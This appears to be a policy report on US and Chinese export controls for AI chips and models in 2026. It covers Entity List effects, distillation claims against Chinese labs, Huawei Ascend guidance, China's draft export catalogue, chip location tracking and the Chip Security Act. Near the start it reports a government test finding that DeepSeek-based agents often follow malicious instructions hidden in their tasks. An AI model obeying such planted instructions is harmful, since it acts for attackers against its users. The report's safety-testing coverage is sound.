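Public documents show no general ban on private use of Chinese models as of early December, but the US government has restricted its own use. The defence act that President Trump signed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, so a foreign company that supplies the Pentagon should check its contract before building on them. BIS also put the developer Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) on the Entity List in January 2025. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) carried an objection from China's commerce ministry in October. Because Washington has acted against individual developers, a buyer should look up the developer by name on the day it signs and again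 before each renewal.

If Commerce revived the supply-chain rules, they would apply to business in the United States. A Jakarta software company could still use Kimi K3 for Indonesian customers but might have to remove it from a product it sells in Texas.

The government has also issued security warnings. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their task. Running the model on local servers keeps a company's data away from China but does not fix this weakness. The centre tested a model from May 2025, so a buyer should repeat the test on the model it plans to use.

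### What an Entity List entry would do to a user

The Entity List restricts sending items to a listed company but doesn't restrict receiving them from it. If BIS listed Moonshot, a company in Jakarta could still download Kimi K3, because published weights are outside the EAR and the download sends nothing controlled to Moonshot. A listing has little effect on distribution, as Zhipu's case shows. Eighteen months after BIS listed Zhipu, *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI as China closes gap* (The Business Times, 2026) counted Zhipu's latest model among those that rival American ones.

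The user would need to be more careful about anything it sent to the developer. Shipping the developer an American server for testing would probably require a licence, and using the developer's online service could too. For example, an Indonesian oil company that pasted an American manufacturer's unpublished pump drawings into Zhipu's chatbot would be sending US technology to a company on the Entity List.

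Treasury sanctions could freeze payments to the developer and would make it hard to pay in dollars. An Entity List entry does not freeze payments, but American websites that host the weights might take them down after a listing, even if the law did not require it. This is another reason to keep a local copy.

American officials might also argue that a model is tainted because its developer trained it on smuggled chips. The Diffusion Rule's control on models trained abroad could have supported that argument, but BIS has rescinded the rule, so a user of published weights now faces little risk from it.

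### Distillation

American developers' main complaint is that Chinese companies copied American models' abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The weaker model can learn how the stronger one reasons through a problem or corrects faulty code, even though its developer never obtains the stronger model's weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By July Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, was saying that "virtually all of China's leading labs" were distilling American models, and that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped them do it (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In August Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent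 publicly asked whether Chinese developers were "using stolen materials" (CNA, 2026, *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley*).

Going by the February figures, distillation seems to supplement ordinary training rather than replace it. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. But a small number of well-chosen answers can help a lot late in training, when a model learns to write code or use tools. Chhabra estimates that distillation has shortened the United States' lead by several months. Outsiders cannot check that estimate, and Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls when Chhabra gave it.

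DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, in material published with its paper in *Nature*. It said it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it collected contained many of them. That explanation is plausible for V3, but it does not explain the accounts that Anthropic traced later. Other Chinese replies address the threatened restrictions more than the evidence. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, told Global Times that American companies' use of Chinese models was a natural market choice.

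Downloading a distilled model does not break Anthropic's terms of service, which bind only Anthropic's customers. A company with a Claude subscription could break them by using Claude's answers to improve its copy of Kimi K3, since the terms forbid using those answers to train competing models. Anthropic may also close the accounts of companies that resell access to Claude in third countries if their customers include Chinese developers.

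### Which American companies want restrictions

Five people told The Business Times that OpenAI and Anthropic have raised concerns about Chinese open models with regulators in Washington. On 24 July Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also defended open source. Both signed a letter supporting open source, as did executives at Meta, Palantir and IBM.

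Each side's position fits its commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and lose customers to free ones, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Microsoft rents out the servers. Both sides also make valid points. Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public, as OpenAI and Anthropic argue, and many smaller companies do rely on open models. The division matters to foreign buyers because it makes a broad American ban less likely, as some of the country's largest companies would fight it. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) listed the treatment of Chinese open models as one of three questions officials had yet to settle.

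### Huawei's Ascend chips

American rules restrict Chinese chips much more than Chinese models. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors. The guidance relies on General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids anyone to buy, finance, store, use or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that someone has violated the rules in connection with it.

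BIS reasons that a Chinese chip powerful enough to fall under 3A090 was almost certainly designed with American software or made on American machines, so the foreign direct product rule brings it under the EAR. Because Huawei is on the Entity List, the foundry that makes its chips would have needed a licence to make and deliver them, and BIS presumes that nobody obtained one. On this reasoning, anyone who uses the chips may be violating General Prohibition 10, even in a country that has no such rule.

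The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, but its reasoning applies to any Chinese chip above the thresholds. Outside estimates put the 910C at about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 12,800. Huawei announced 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for its newer Ascend 950, which gives a TPP of 8,000. Both figures are well above the threshold for 3A090.a.

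In its first press release, BIS said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It soon replaced this with a warning about the "risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models. The new wording was less provocative, which mattered because Washington and Beijing had agreed a trade truce the day before. It was also more accurate, because a violation depends on what the user knows. But BIS kept the legal argument, and publishing it made it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance.

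If a data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur is offered 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, BIS tells it to ask the supplier for proof of two authorisations, one for sending the chip's design to the foundry and one for sending the finished chips back. Huawei is very unlikely to have either. If the company buys the chips anyway, it risks fines and the loss of American supplies. A company that will never need Nvidia's chips, American software or a dollar loan might accept that risk, but few data centres are in that position. The guidance makes an exception for obtaining a single chip for technical analysis, but that would not cover this purchase.

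Governments have noticed the risk too. Later that month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend processors by 2026. The minister's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later, Bloomberg reported.

A customer in Jakarta who sends requests to a Chinese model running on Ascend chips in Shenzhen faces less legal risk than one who holds the chips. General Prohibition 10 has no exception for remote use, but the remote customer doesn't hold the chips and usually doesn't know which ones process a request.

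### China's draft controls on AI technology

China controls technology exports through a catalogue. Companies may not export technology listed as prohibited, need a licence to export technology listed as restricted, and can export any other technology once they register the contract, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and accepted comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). They had not published a final version by early December.

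The draft would prohibit exports of models trained on what China classifies as "core" state data and of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The restricted list would matter to more foreign customers. 荣智慧 (2026), in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, reports that a large model's core technology would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

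- training took 10²⁶ or more operations;
- the model has 2 trillion or more parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first figure is the one the Diffusion Rule used for American model weights. The third could complicate contracts, because a ranking changes whenever a competitor releases a model, so a deal could become subject to the controls between signing and delivery. The controls would also restrict some agents, such as those that can choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools 90% of the time. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the list also includes the design of advanced AI chips. The controls cover the technology, not products made with it, so they would not stop Huawei from selling finished Ascend servers abroad.

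The ministries exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but their published versions are exempt. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would be controlled because of its ranking instead, but its weights are also public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the parameter limit and closed, so it is not exempt.

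The exemption covers models that developers have already published, but publishing a new one would count as an export. The ministry promises automatic licences for new releases in an interview, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (凤凰网, 2026). Automatic licences are fast, but officials could still use the licensing step to delay a release. Trivium China, a research firm, mentions reported talks between the ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu that could change how Chinese developers release their model weights. A foreign company can therefore be more confident of continuing to use a version it has downloaded than of getting the next one.

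The ministry also distinguishes between a model and the services built on it. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would be an export. Letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) would not, nor would providing a light version that runs on the customer's own device. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) makes the same distinction. Commerce Secretary Lutnick took almost the opposite position in June, when he treated online use of Anthropic's models as an export.

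Until the final catalogue takes effect, Chinese exporters must register before they transfer any listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign owner take control of it. The requirement also covers exports that had started but not finished by 16 October. Exporters must give the names of both parties, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price, but the announcement describes no approval step. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article.

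The condition about foreign owners probably reflects the case of Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the sale in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that the sale was cancelled. A foreign investor in a relocated Chinese AI company should ask where the company's engineers developed the technology, since moving to Singapore did not stop China from blocking the Manus sale.

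### A bank in Jakarta

Suppose an Indonesian bank is choosing between two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0, to run on servers in Jakarta so that customer data stays in the country.

At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes of memory. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so the bank needs at least ten chips, which means two eight-chip servers. The seller needs a BIS licence to deliver new servers to Indonesia, but running a Chinese model is not in itself a ground for refusal. The bank could also rent the servers from an American cloud company in Jakarta without applying for anything.

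ERNIE 5.0 raises more questions, because Baidu would have to hand over unpublished weights or run the model itself.

| Arrangement | Under China's draft, once final | Under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on the bank's H200s | exempt | licence for new chips only |
| ERNIE 5.0 on the bank's H200s | Baidu needs a licence | licence for new chips only |
| ERNIE 5.0 on H200s that Baidu buys for Jakarta | automatic licence | presumption of denial |
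| ERNIE 5.0 through Baidu's API | not covered | no licence for the bank |
| Either model on Ascend chips | same as on H200s | probable violation |

If the bank signs a deal for a local copy of ERNIE 5.0 now, Baidu has to register the deal before delivery. Once the catalogue is final, the wait could be much longer. China's technology export regulations give officials 30 working days to decide whether a restricted export may go ahead in principle, and the exporter may negotiate its substance only after they approve. The licence can take another 15 working days. The bank should make payment depend on Baidu's registration or licence, and keep Kimi K3 ready in case officials refuse.

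### Where the two countries' rules conflict

The two governments prefer different owners for the servers. China's ministry considers a restricted model safer in a data centre that a Chinese company built and runs, so it offers an automatic licence there. BIS applies a presumption of denial to advanced chips for that kind of data centre. If the bank owns the servers instead, American approval becomes easier to get and Chinese approval harder.

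As a compromise, Baidu could rent two servers from an Indonesian operator and serve the bank from them. Their sixteen H200s would have a combined TPP of about 250,000, which is 2% of the threshold for the remote-access rule. But the Chinese ministry may not regard rented servers as Baidu's own cloud, so Baidu should ask before promising a delivery date. Ascend servers owned by Baidu would fully satisfy Beijing, but they would expose the Indonesian data centre housing them to General Prohibition 10.

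Refusing Chinese chips can also cause legal trouble. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measures against Ascend chips might violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. That law lets Chinese companies sue in Chinese courts. If the bank ordered Ascend servers and then cancelled because of the BIS guidance, Huawei could sue it there, and any branch or assets in China would be at risk. A bank with no business in China has much less to lose. Either way, checking the American rules before ordering is safer than citing them to cancel an order.

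The governments may also disagree about disclosing information. An American licence application can require details of a Chinese supplier's owners and engineers, and BIS may want to inspect the site where the chips are. A Chinese developer may be unwilling or legally unable to provide those details, or to admit American officials to a site that holds its unpublished weights. China has begun to enforce its objections to foreign investigations. On 19 August its justice ministry ruled that the European Union had exercised improper jurisdiction over Chinese entities while investigating the retailer JD.com, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). The ruling does not concern AI, but China could raise the same objection to BIS's questions to Baidu.

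An Indonesian bank with two servers can use a Chinese model alongside an American cloud contract, but Gulf companies face a harder choice because they buy far more American chips. The Commerce Department attached strict security and reporting conditions to the Blackwell sales it authorised in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. A company with such an authorisation should read those conditions before it gives a Chinese developer's engineers access to the same site. A Gulf company planning to buy tens of thousands of Nvidia chips may have to give up Chinese hardware first. The Emirati buyer, G42, had already removed Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

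## Technical tests and security standards as conditions of access

The US government increasingly wants physical evidence as well as paperwork before it allows AI chips to be exported. This evidence can be a laboratory measurement, a chip's response to a remote server, or an inspection of a data centre. Only one of the requirements below is currently binding US law.

| Requirement | Who has to meet it | Status in early December 2026 |
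|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | exporters of H200-class chips to China and Macau | in force |
| Nvidia's location software | cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips | Nvidia's own condition of sale |
| Chip Security Act | suppliers and owners of AI chips abroad | proposed |
| Validated end-user programme | data centres that want deliveries without separate licences | voluntary |
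| American AI Exports Program | groups of companies selling complete AI systems | voluntary |
| Pax Silica | governments | voluntary |

### The laboratory test for chips bound for China

The January 2026 rule requires a laboratory to check every shipment of H200-class chips before it leaves the United States for China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts only laboratories that are headquartered in the United States and not controlled by a company with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The laboratory may not own a stake in anyone involved in the deal or earn anything from it except a testing fee. BIS's explanation of the rule is stricter and excludes laboratories with "any ties to manufacturers or suppliers", so it is unclear whether a laboratory that does a lot of other work for Nvidia would qualify.

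The test must take place in the "customs territory" of the United States. American customs law treats foreign trade zones as outside that territory, so an exporter probably cannot avoid the 25% duty by testing H200s inside a zone and sending them straight on to China.

The laboratory has to confirm that four properties are no higher than the exporter declared. The H200 figures come from Nvidia's data sheet.

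| Property | H200 | Limit for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | below 21,000 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 4,800 gigabytes a second | below 6,500 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (links to other chips and the server) | about 1,030 gigabytes a second | none |
| Memory packaged with the chip | 141 gigabytes | none |

The laboratory can test a sample that it chooses itself, and BIS sets no minimum sample size. Suppose 20 chips in a shipment of 1,000 are faster than the exporter declared. A laboratory that tests 50 at random has about a 35% chance of missing all 20. If it tests 150, the chance falls to about 4%.

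Testing can reveal that a chip is too powerful for its licence, or that the exporter shipped a different chip model. But it measures only the chip's performance at the time of the test. This hardly matters for the H200, which Nvidia sells at full speed. It would matter more for a chip like the H20, which has much of its computing power disabled, because the rule does not require the laboratory to check whether a buyer could re-enable it.

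Testing chips in a California laboratory cannot show who will use them in Shenzhen. The test can detect whether Nvidia has shipped the wrong model, but that is fairly unlikely because Nvidia would be putting its licences at risk. A buyer is more likely to pass genuine H200s to a prohibited user after the test.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Location verification checks where chips are after delivery. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make it a condition of export. Huizenga offered a version of the act as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026 (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

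Under that text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. This means a reliable way to check whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo. Commerce could accept:

- regular audits or stocktakes at the buyer's site;
- statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company that controls them or another company Commerce trusts;
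- signals between the chip and a trusted server that show roughly where it is;
- other methods that give similar confidence.

The choice is wider than in a version filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) the previous August, which required a mechanism for verifying location. Commerce could also vary the requirements by region and company, so a buyer in Malaysia might face stricter checks than one in Germany.

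The requirement would apply to chips designed or marketed for data centres. Chips already abroad would come under it at their next transfer. If the Kuala Lumpur operator in the earlier example sold some of its H200s to a company in Penang after the rule took effect, those chips would need an approved mechanism. The act would neither require nor forbid Commerce to demand location checks that need changes to a chip's hardware.

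Commerce could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require anyone involved in selling or guarding the chips to supply this information. It would have to propose flexible arrangements for countries that restrict sending such data abroad.

### How a signal's delay limits a chip's distance

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate AI chips, because the signals often fail to penetrate data-centre walls and smugglers can fake them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a method that uses "landmark" servers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes to arrive. The chip can prove its identity by signing the reply with a secret key stored inside it.

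Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a signal through optical fibre takes 10 milliseconds to reach the chip and return, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, and usually much closer, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make light in a fibre travel faster. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre, so a cautious regulator would allow for 1,500 kilometres.

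The usefulness of the result depends on where the landmarks are. Suppose a company says its chips are in Bangkok, and a landmark there measures a round trip of 10 milliseconds. The chips could still be in China, because Yunnan province begins a little over 800 kilometres away. A round trip of 2 milliseconds would rule out China, because it would put the chips within 200 kilometres of the landmark, or 300 with the radio allowance. Using several landmarks narrows the area further.

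A smuggler could avoid the check by keeping the chips offline, but an honest operator may also run an isolated network or have a broken connection. A missing reply is therefore a reason to investigate. The June text would let Commerce require companies to report failed checks once they have had a reasonable time for repairs.

Stealing the secret key is a more serious attack, because another machine near the landmark could then reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The method also cannot detect remote use, since a chip in Johor gives the same reply whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. An operator would still need the customer checks in the November rule.

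CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that location verification would help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs. It describes the cost of the method as "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends combining the signals with physical inspections and having an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers. This seems a sensible reading of the evidence, because a regulator with few inspectors abroad would gain a good deal from knowing which sites to visit first, even if some of the leads were caused by broken cables rather than smuggling.

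### Nvidia's objections and its own tracking software

Nvidia has opposed security mandates with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill "explicitly forbids" such features (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, *The Chip Security Act*).

The June text is weaker than that. It provides that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area, but it leaves Commerce's other powers intact. It does not ban kill switches, though the wording offers some reassurance to foreign buyers worried about remote shutdown.

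The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that run on the chips, including those in allied countries. The risk depends on the design. A short program that signs a reply offers attackers less to exploit than one that reports on everything the server does, though even a good design adds code that someone has to secure. The June text leaves the design largely to Commerce. It neither directs the department to require features that would meaningfully undermine the chips' cybersecurity nor prohibits it from doing so.

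The industry also doubted that tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that Democratic congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not comment.

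Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November, after Jensen Huang had returned as chief executive, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

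Nvidia says the tool covers over 100,000 data-centre chips. At the H200 price assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would be worth $2.75 billion, or about 2% of Nvidia's sales in its latest quarter, so the company has shown that tracking works on a modest scale. Because customers run the tool themselves, it is a better check on honest companies than on smugglers.

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the tool is free and that the changes especially affect Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore. A neocloud that refused to install it would not break American law but might lose its supplier. Before signing, it should find out what data leaves the site, who at Nvidia can see it and when Nvidia would pass it to BIS. Contracts with customers such as banks or hospitals may restrict this monitoring.

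Tracking could also make American chips harder to sell in China. When the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it mentioned American proposals to put tracking functions in exported chips.

### The bill's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to Legis1. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, then gave the last approval that leaders needed to add it and two other chip bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported on 8 December that the newly released text of the defence bill would require businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it that week.

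If the final law keeps the June deadlines and the president signs it on 20 December 2026, Commerce will have to report to Congress by 18 July 2027, propose regulations by 16 September 2027 and issue a final rule by 20 December 2027. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice.

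A data centre ordering chips for 2028 should ask the supplier to provide any required mechanism at no extra cost. It should also make sure its leases and customer contracts allow an audit.

### Security approval for data centres

Data centres can already submit to tougher security checks in return for easier deliveries. In October 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user programme to them, under which approved sites do not need a separate licence for each delivery.

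The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State must all agree to approve a data centre. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the data centre may have to accept on-site compliance reviews, maintain extensive physical and digital security and submit regular reports. BIS may also want assurances from the host government. It lists each approved site's operator and location in the EAR, so anyone can check whether a data centre is approved.

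The programme would suit an operator that plans to add chips every few months in a country where deliveries need licences, as they now do in Malaysia. A company making one purchase would do better to apply for an ordinary licence. The Diffusion Rule, which BIS rescinded in November, had its own version of the programme, so an operator should ask which terms apply before it pays for new security systems. BIS can also withdraw the status, as it did from Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China with about four months' notice.

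### American AI as a package

The American AI Exports Program is meant to help American companies sell whole AI systems abroad. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set it up in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to, so governments do not join the program themselves. If Commerce selects a package, federal agencies can support it with loans, guarantees or insurance.

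The packages must comply with American export controls, and a package's selection does not replace an export licence. Buyers also have to weigh cheaper finance against less freedom to choose suppliers. A government that bought a $100 million package with an $80 million loan at two percentage points below the market rate would save $1.6 million in interest in the first year. If the contract committed it to an American model that cost $2 million a year more than running an open one on the same servers, the extra cost would exceed that saving. The buyer should therefore ask for separate prices for each part of the package and the right to replace the model.

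Pax Silica is an intergovernmental agreement that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to build AI supply chains among partner countries, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India were among those that joined in early 2026. Members agree to reduce risky dependencies and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern, but the declaration is not legally binding.

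Joining Pax Silica has not exempted members from American controls. BIS added Singapore to its list of diversion-risk countries less than a year after Singapore signed. Members also lost access to Fable 5 in June, when the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic cut off users everywhere. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, defended those brief curbs as a way to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

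### Wider access or dependence on American suppliers

Supporters argue that technical standards would let more countries buy American chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that without location verification, BIS must either impose broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese alternatives, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. With verification, it could approve sales that it would otherwise refuse. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would be asked to recommend easier rules for countries whose chips have these mechanisms, but it would not have to adopt its own recommendations.

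The standards can also bind buyers more closely to American companies. An American cloud company in Johor could meet the Chip Security Act by certifying that it still controls its chips. A Malaysian competitor could do the same only if Commerce recognised it as reliable, and might otherwise have to accept audits or location checks. The American company already avoids the new licence requirement for Malaysia, so the act could widen its advantage. A data centre that builds its compliance system around Nvidia's tool will also find it harder to change chip suppliers.

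So far the second effect is easier to see. Pax Silica has brought Singapore no relief from licensing, and Nvidia's new condition does not exempt a neocloud from any BIS requirement. Validated end-user status is the main exception, because it removes the need for individual licences. A government such as Malaysia's could ask for a similar exchange, offering to support location checks and inspections at its data centres if BIS agreed to take the country off the diversion-risk list once the checks had worked for a year.

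## The case for restricting sales to China and the case for allowing them

In Washington, supporters of restriction believe American chips fill a shortage that China will need years to end by itself. Supporters of conditional sales believe China will manage without the chips, and that refusing to sell them mostly helps Huawei. Researchers have tried to measure most of the claims on both sides, and the measurements improved a lot in 2026.

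### Who holds which position

Supporters of restricting sales argue that AI developers need many chips to run experiments, train the final model and answer customers' requests. China can make few good ones because American and allied controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of its factories, so an imported Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power instead of replacing a Chinese chip. Supporters also expect some of that power to serve the Chinese military, since Beijing can require private companies to help it.

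In Congress, Republicans such as Brian Mast and Jim Banks and Democrats such as Elizabeth Warren hold this view. In industry, Anthropic does too. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts from the same premise in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations after President Trump decided to allow H200 sales, Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 licences, argued that three million of the chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Parts of the administration also lean towards restrictions. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the remote-access rule, and The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had advised Trump against letting Nvidia sell China a Blackwell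 chip.

Supporters of conditional sale answer that China will build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, and will do so faster if its companies have nobody else to buy from. They argue that if Nvidia sells them chips that are a generation or two old, the United States keeps its lead, Nvidia earns money for research, and Chinese programmers keep writing software for American hardware. Trump has acted on this view, and his adviser David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have argued for it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has warned about what American chipmakers would lose without Chinese customers. Few members of Congress defend the sales in public.

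Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick fits neither camp. In July 2025 he said Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, he also said the United States had to resume chip sales to get China to ship critical materials again. That argument treats chips as something to bargain with. By November, according to The Wall Street Journal, he opposed Blackwell sales. Microsoft is also hard to place. It took Nvidia's side in the argument over open models that The Business Times described, but in 2025 it backed a bill that would have made Nvidia serve American buyers before Chinese ones.

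### Does a shortage of computing power hold China back?

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. It has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the data centre's computing power mainly from satellite pictures. The researchers look for buildings with running cooling towers, work out how much power that cooling implies, and convert the power into chips, which they believe are Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. For August 2026, they estimate 170 megawatts and computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Colossus 2 would have the equivalent of about 1.2 million at that time. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre had the equivalent of about 80,000 in August 2024, so Horinger reached that size two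 years later.

Supporters of restriction can cite the 7% figure, while opponents can respond that Huawei built the site with its own chips and more than quadrupled its capacity in 14 months.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The figure for China understates what Chinese companies can use, because servers they rent in Malaysia count towards Malaysia.

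China might have had less computing power than the United States even without controls, because its AI companies have less money, but money cannot be the whole explanation. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Yet in the applications BIS had received by May, Chinese companies asked to buy 3.4 million H200-class chips, worth about $95 billion at the price assumed earlier. Even if they asked for twice what they needed, they wanted far more chips than they had.

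It is less clear how much the shortage affects the models. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said in June that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked this with a standard approximation:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

LongCat uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens, so training took about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham assumes that the chips were similar to the Ascend 910B and ran at 30% of their peak speed. On those assumptions, training would have taken about 33 days, which makes the claim believable. LongCat is a competent model but ranks below the leading ones.

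Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is much better than Meituan's model, probably took a little over twice as many operations to train, if Moonshot used as much text. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could train K3 in about 49 days, while 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s would need about five. The final training run may use only a fifth of the computing power that goes into a model, with much of the rest used for experiments. A Chinese company can therefore train a good model on Chinese chips, but it can try far fewer ideas first than it could on Nvidia's.

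More computing power does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 and OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of model ability.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most careful test of a Chinese model in 2026 comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April on nine sets of tasks, covering cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It combined the results with a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

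chance of solving a task = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The method estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, which puts all the models on one scale.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 13 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

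DeepSeek's own tests implied a lag of only about two months. The difference comes from the choice of tasks. On one set of competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a test that CAISI wrote and kept private, in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%, respectively. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests deserve more weight.

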